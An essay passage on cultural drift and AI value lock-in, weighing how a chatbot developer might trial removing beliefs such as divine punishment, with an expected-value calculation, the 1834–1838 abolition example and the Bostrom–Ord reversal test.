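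*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, compares cultures to species. Hanson thinks that competition between species matters more than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. If he is right, a society could lose a value it depends on and has no existing substitute for, and little would push it to recover. The main remaining pressure would be differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect.

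Hanson's argument is a weaker defence of old values than it may seem. If conditions change as fast as he says, values that suited peasants may not suit anyone today. Selection also favours whatever spreads, which may not improve people's lives, and in the past it often worked through war and famine. Nor is selection the only way to correct a mistake. In the theory in *Cultural Evolution*, a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, parents also adapt what they teach and societies borrow from each other. Languages change constantly without becoming useless, but their speakers find out at once when nobody understands them, while a society that is slowly losing trust gets no such signal.

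In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warned that advanced AI could let one group lock in its values more or less permanently. He thinks the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable, so locking in the values of 1700 might have made slavery last. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, compares this danger with one in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where a single generation gains the power to decide what all later ones will value. Even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be few compared with the people it affected. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem, because it starts from living people.

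Lewis also contrasted two fathers who teach their sons that it is noble to die for one's country. One believes it and passes on what he was taught. The other merely finds it useful for his son to believe it, which Lewis called propaganda. A grandmother who warns a boy that God saw him steal is like the first father, while a developer who preserves her warning because it reduces theft is like the second.

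Developers can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose, because an AI's values have to come from somewhere, as Carlsmith notes. MacAskill also accepts that some things, such as free speech and the freedom to move between societies, may have to be permanent to keep the rest open.

Holding values steady limits drift but risks lock-in. Hanson and MacAskill both want many different societies, and they differ mainly about what should happen to the ones that go wrong. Hanson wants stronger selection, whereas MacAskill would rely more on argument and on people's freedom to leave. A specification could partly address both concerns by changing slowly and allowing variation between places. It would also need a way for people to undo any change.

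### Trying a removal before making it everywhere

Before a company stops its chatbot from mentioning divine punishment in a country where many people fear it, the company should try to find out how that belief affects behavior. It could have people play the die game in private, or leave wallets in public places, and compare believers with others who live under the same courts. These tests could miss a real effect, just as the planners in Bali failed to see the use of the temples' planting dates.

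If the belief seems to deter cheating, a substitute such as a better court should be working before the belief goes. The company could then make the change in only some regions. It would need the consent of the people there, since nobody should lose their religion because of someone else's experiment. Regions that volunteer may differ from the rest, so the company should choose at random among those that agree.

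The length of the trial depends on how the value works. Pests ruined Balinese harvests within a few years, but if people learn honesty as children from parents who fear God, a change that affects only children will take 30 years to reach half of all adults. Researchers could shorten the wait to about fifteen years by testing fifteen-year-olds who grew up after the change.

Finally, people must be able to return to practices and beliefs they have given up. Farmers can restore a planting calendar in a season, but people who have stopped believing in hell can't simply decide to believe again. Communities that keep the belief are therefore a useful reserve, as long as their members stay willingly. The Africans who received manioc without instructions had no community nearby that knew how to process it.

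A sum with invented numbers shows what a trial can be worth. Suppose that removing a value brings a gain of 1 and has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100. Acting at once is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 on average, so it is better to leave the value alone, which is worth 0. Now suppose that a trial costs 0.1 and catches 90% of the harmful cases before the change spreads. In general, the trial is worth

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × (1 − *d*) × (*L* − *G*) − *c*,

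where *q* is the chance of harm, *G* the gain, *L* the loss, *d* the share of harmful cases that the trial catches, and *c* its cost. With these numbers it comes to 0.95 − 0.495 − 0.1, or about +0.36. The trial turns a bad bet into a slightly good one.

The result depends heavily on *d*. If the trial catches less than about 83% of harmful cases, leaving the value alone is better. A five-year trial of a belief whose effects take a generation to appear might catch only half of them, which would make it worth about −1.6. A short trial could be worse than no trial if a reformer went ahead because no damage was visible.

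Waiting also prolongs any harm the value does. Suppose the value causes the same harm every year it lasts, the trial takes ten years, and people add up the results over fifty. If the trial finds a problem with giving up the value, they keep it for the other forty years.

| Harm per year from keeping the value | Keep it for fifty years | Remove it at once | Run a ten-year trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
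| 0 | 0 | −4 | +0.36 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −4 | −5.5 |

If the value does no yearly harm, the trial is slightly better than keeping the value. At a harm of 0.1 a year, the trial is still the best choice and keeping the value becomes the worst. Above about 0.37 a year, removing the value at once and accepting the risk is better.

Slavery belongs far down such a table. If a planter had asked for ten more years of study, enslaved people would have borne the harm of the delay. When Parliament ended slavery in most British colonies in 1834, it made most of the freed adults work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years. Antigua served as a local trial of immediate freedom. It skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once, without serious disorder. Abolitionists publicized the result, and the other colonies ended apprenticeship early, in 1838.

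A gentle belief in a watchful God probably does little harm each year, though it might do more to a child who lies awake afraid of hell. The people harmed by a belief should have a large say in how long everyone else may wait before changing it.

### Would more of it be bad too?

Some people will oppose any change because they are attached to the way things are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks reducing something would be bad, the test is to ask whether increasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount is about the best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo.

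Anyone who argues that weaker belief in divine punishment would damage cooperation should also say whether stronger belief would improve it. If it would, the argument is consistent, and they should be willing to support more preaching about hell. If stronger belief would also be harmful, they have to explain why today's level is right. That level differs greatly between countries such as Senegal and Denmark, so it can't be right everywhere by coincidence.

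Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons for keeping something at its current level. Evolution may have settled on a level that works, the harm from moving to a new level may outweigh the benefit, or a change in either direction may risk disaster. The evolutionary reason is weak for religion, since belief has changed a great deal within a few generations and is still changing in many countries. The risk of disaster is a stronger reason, and it supports trials more than a permanent ban on change.

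They also describe a double reversal test. Suppose that chatbots start to weaken belief in God, and a country pays for extra religious teaching to keep belief at its old level. Years later the chatbots stop having this effect. If the country keeps paying, belief will rise above the old level. Someone who would keep the teaching seems to think more belief would be better, while someone who would cancel it to stop belief from rising must explain what is special about the old level.

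The test can also be used against reformers. For users like Ruth, who hear about God from almost everyone else they ask for advice, a chatbot that leaves God out of its moral advice is a change, though its developer may see leaving God out as neutral and adding God as an intrusion. A developer who thinks that both more and less religion than the model now offers would be worse has to explain why the amount training happened to produce is right.
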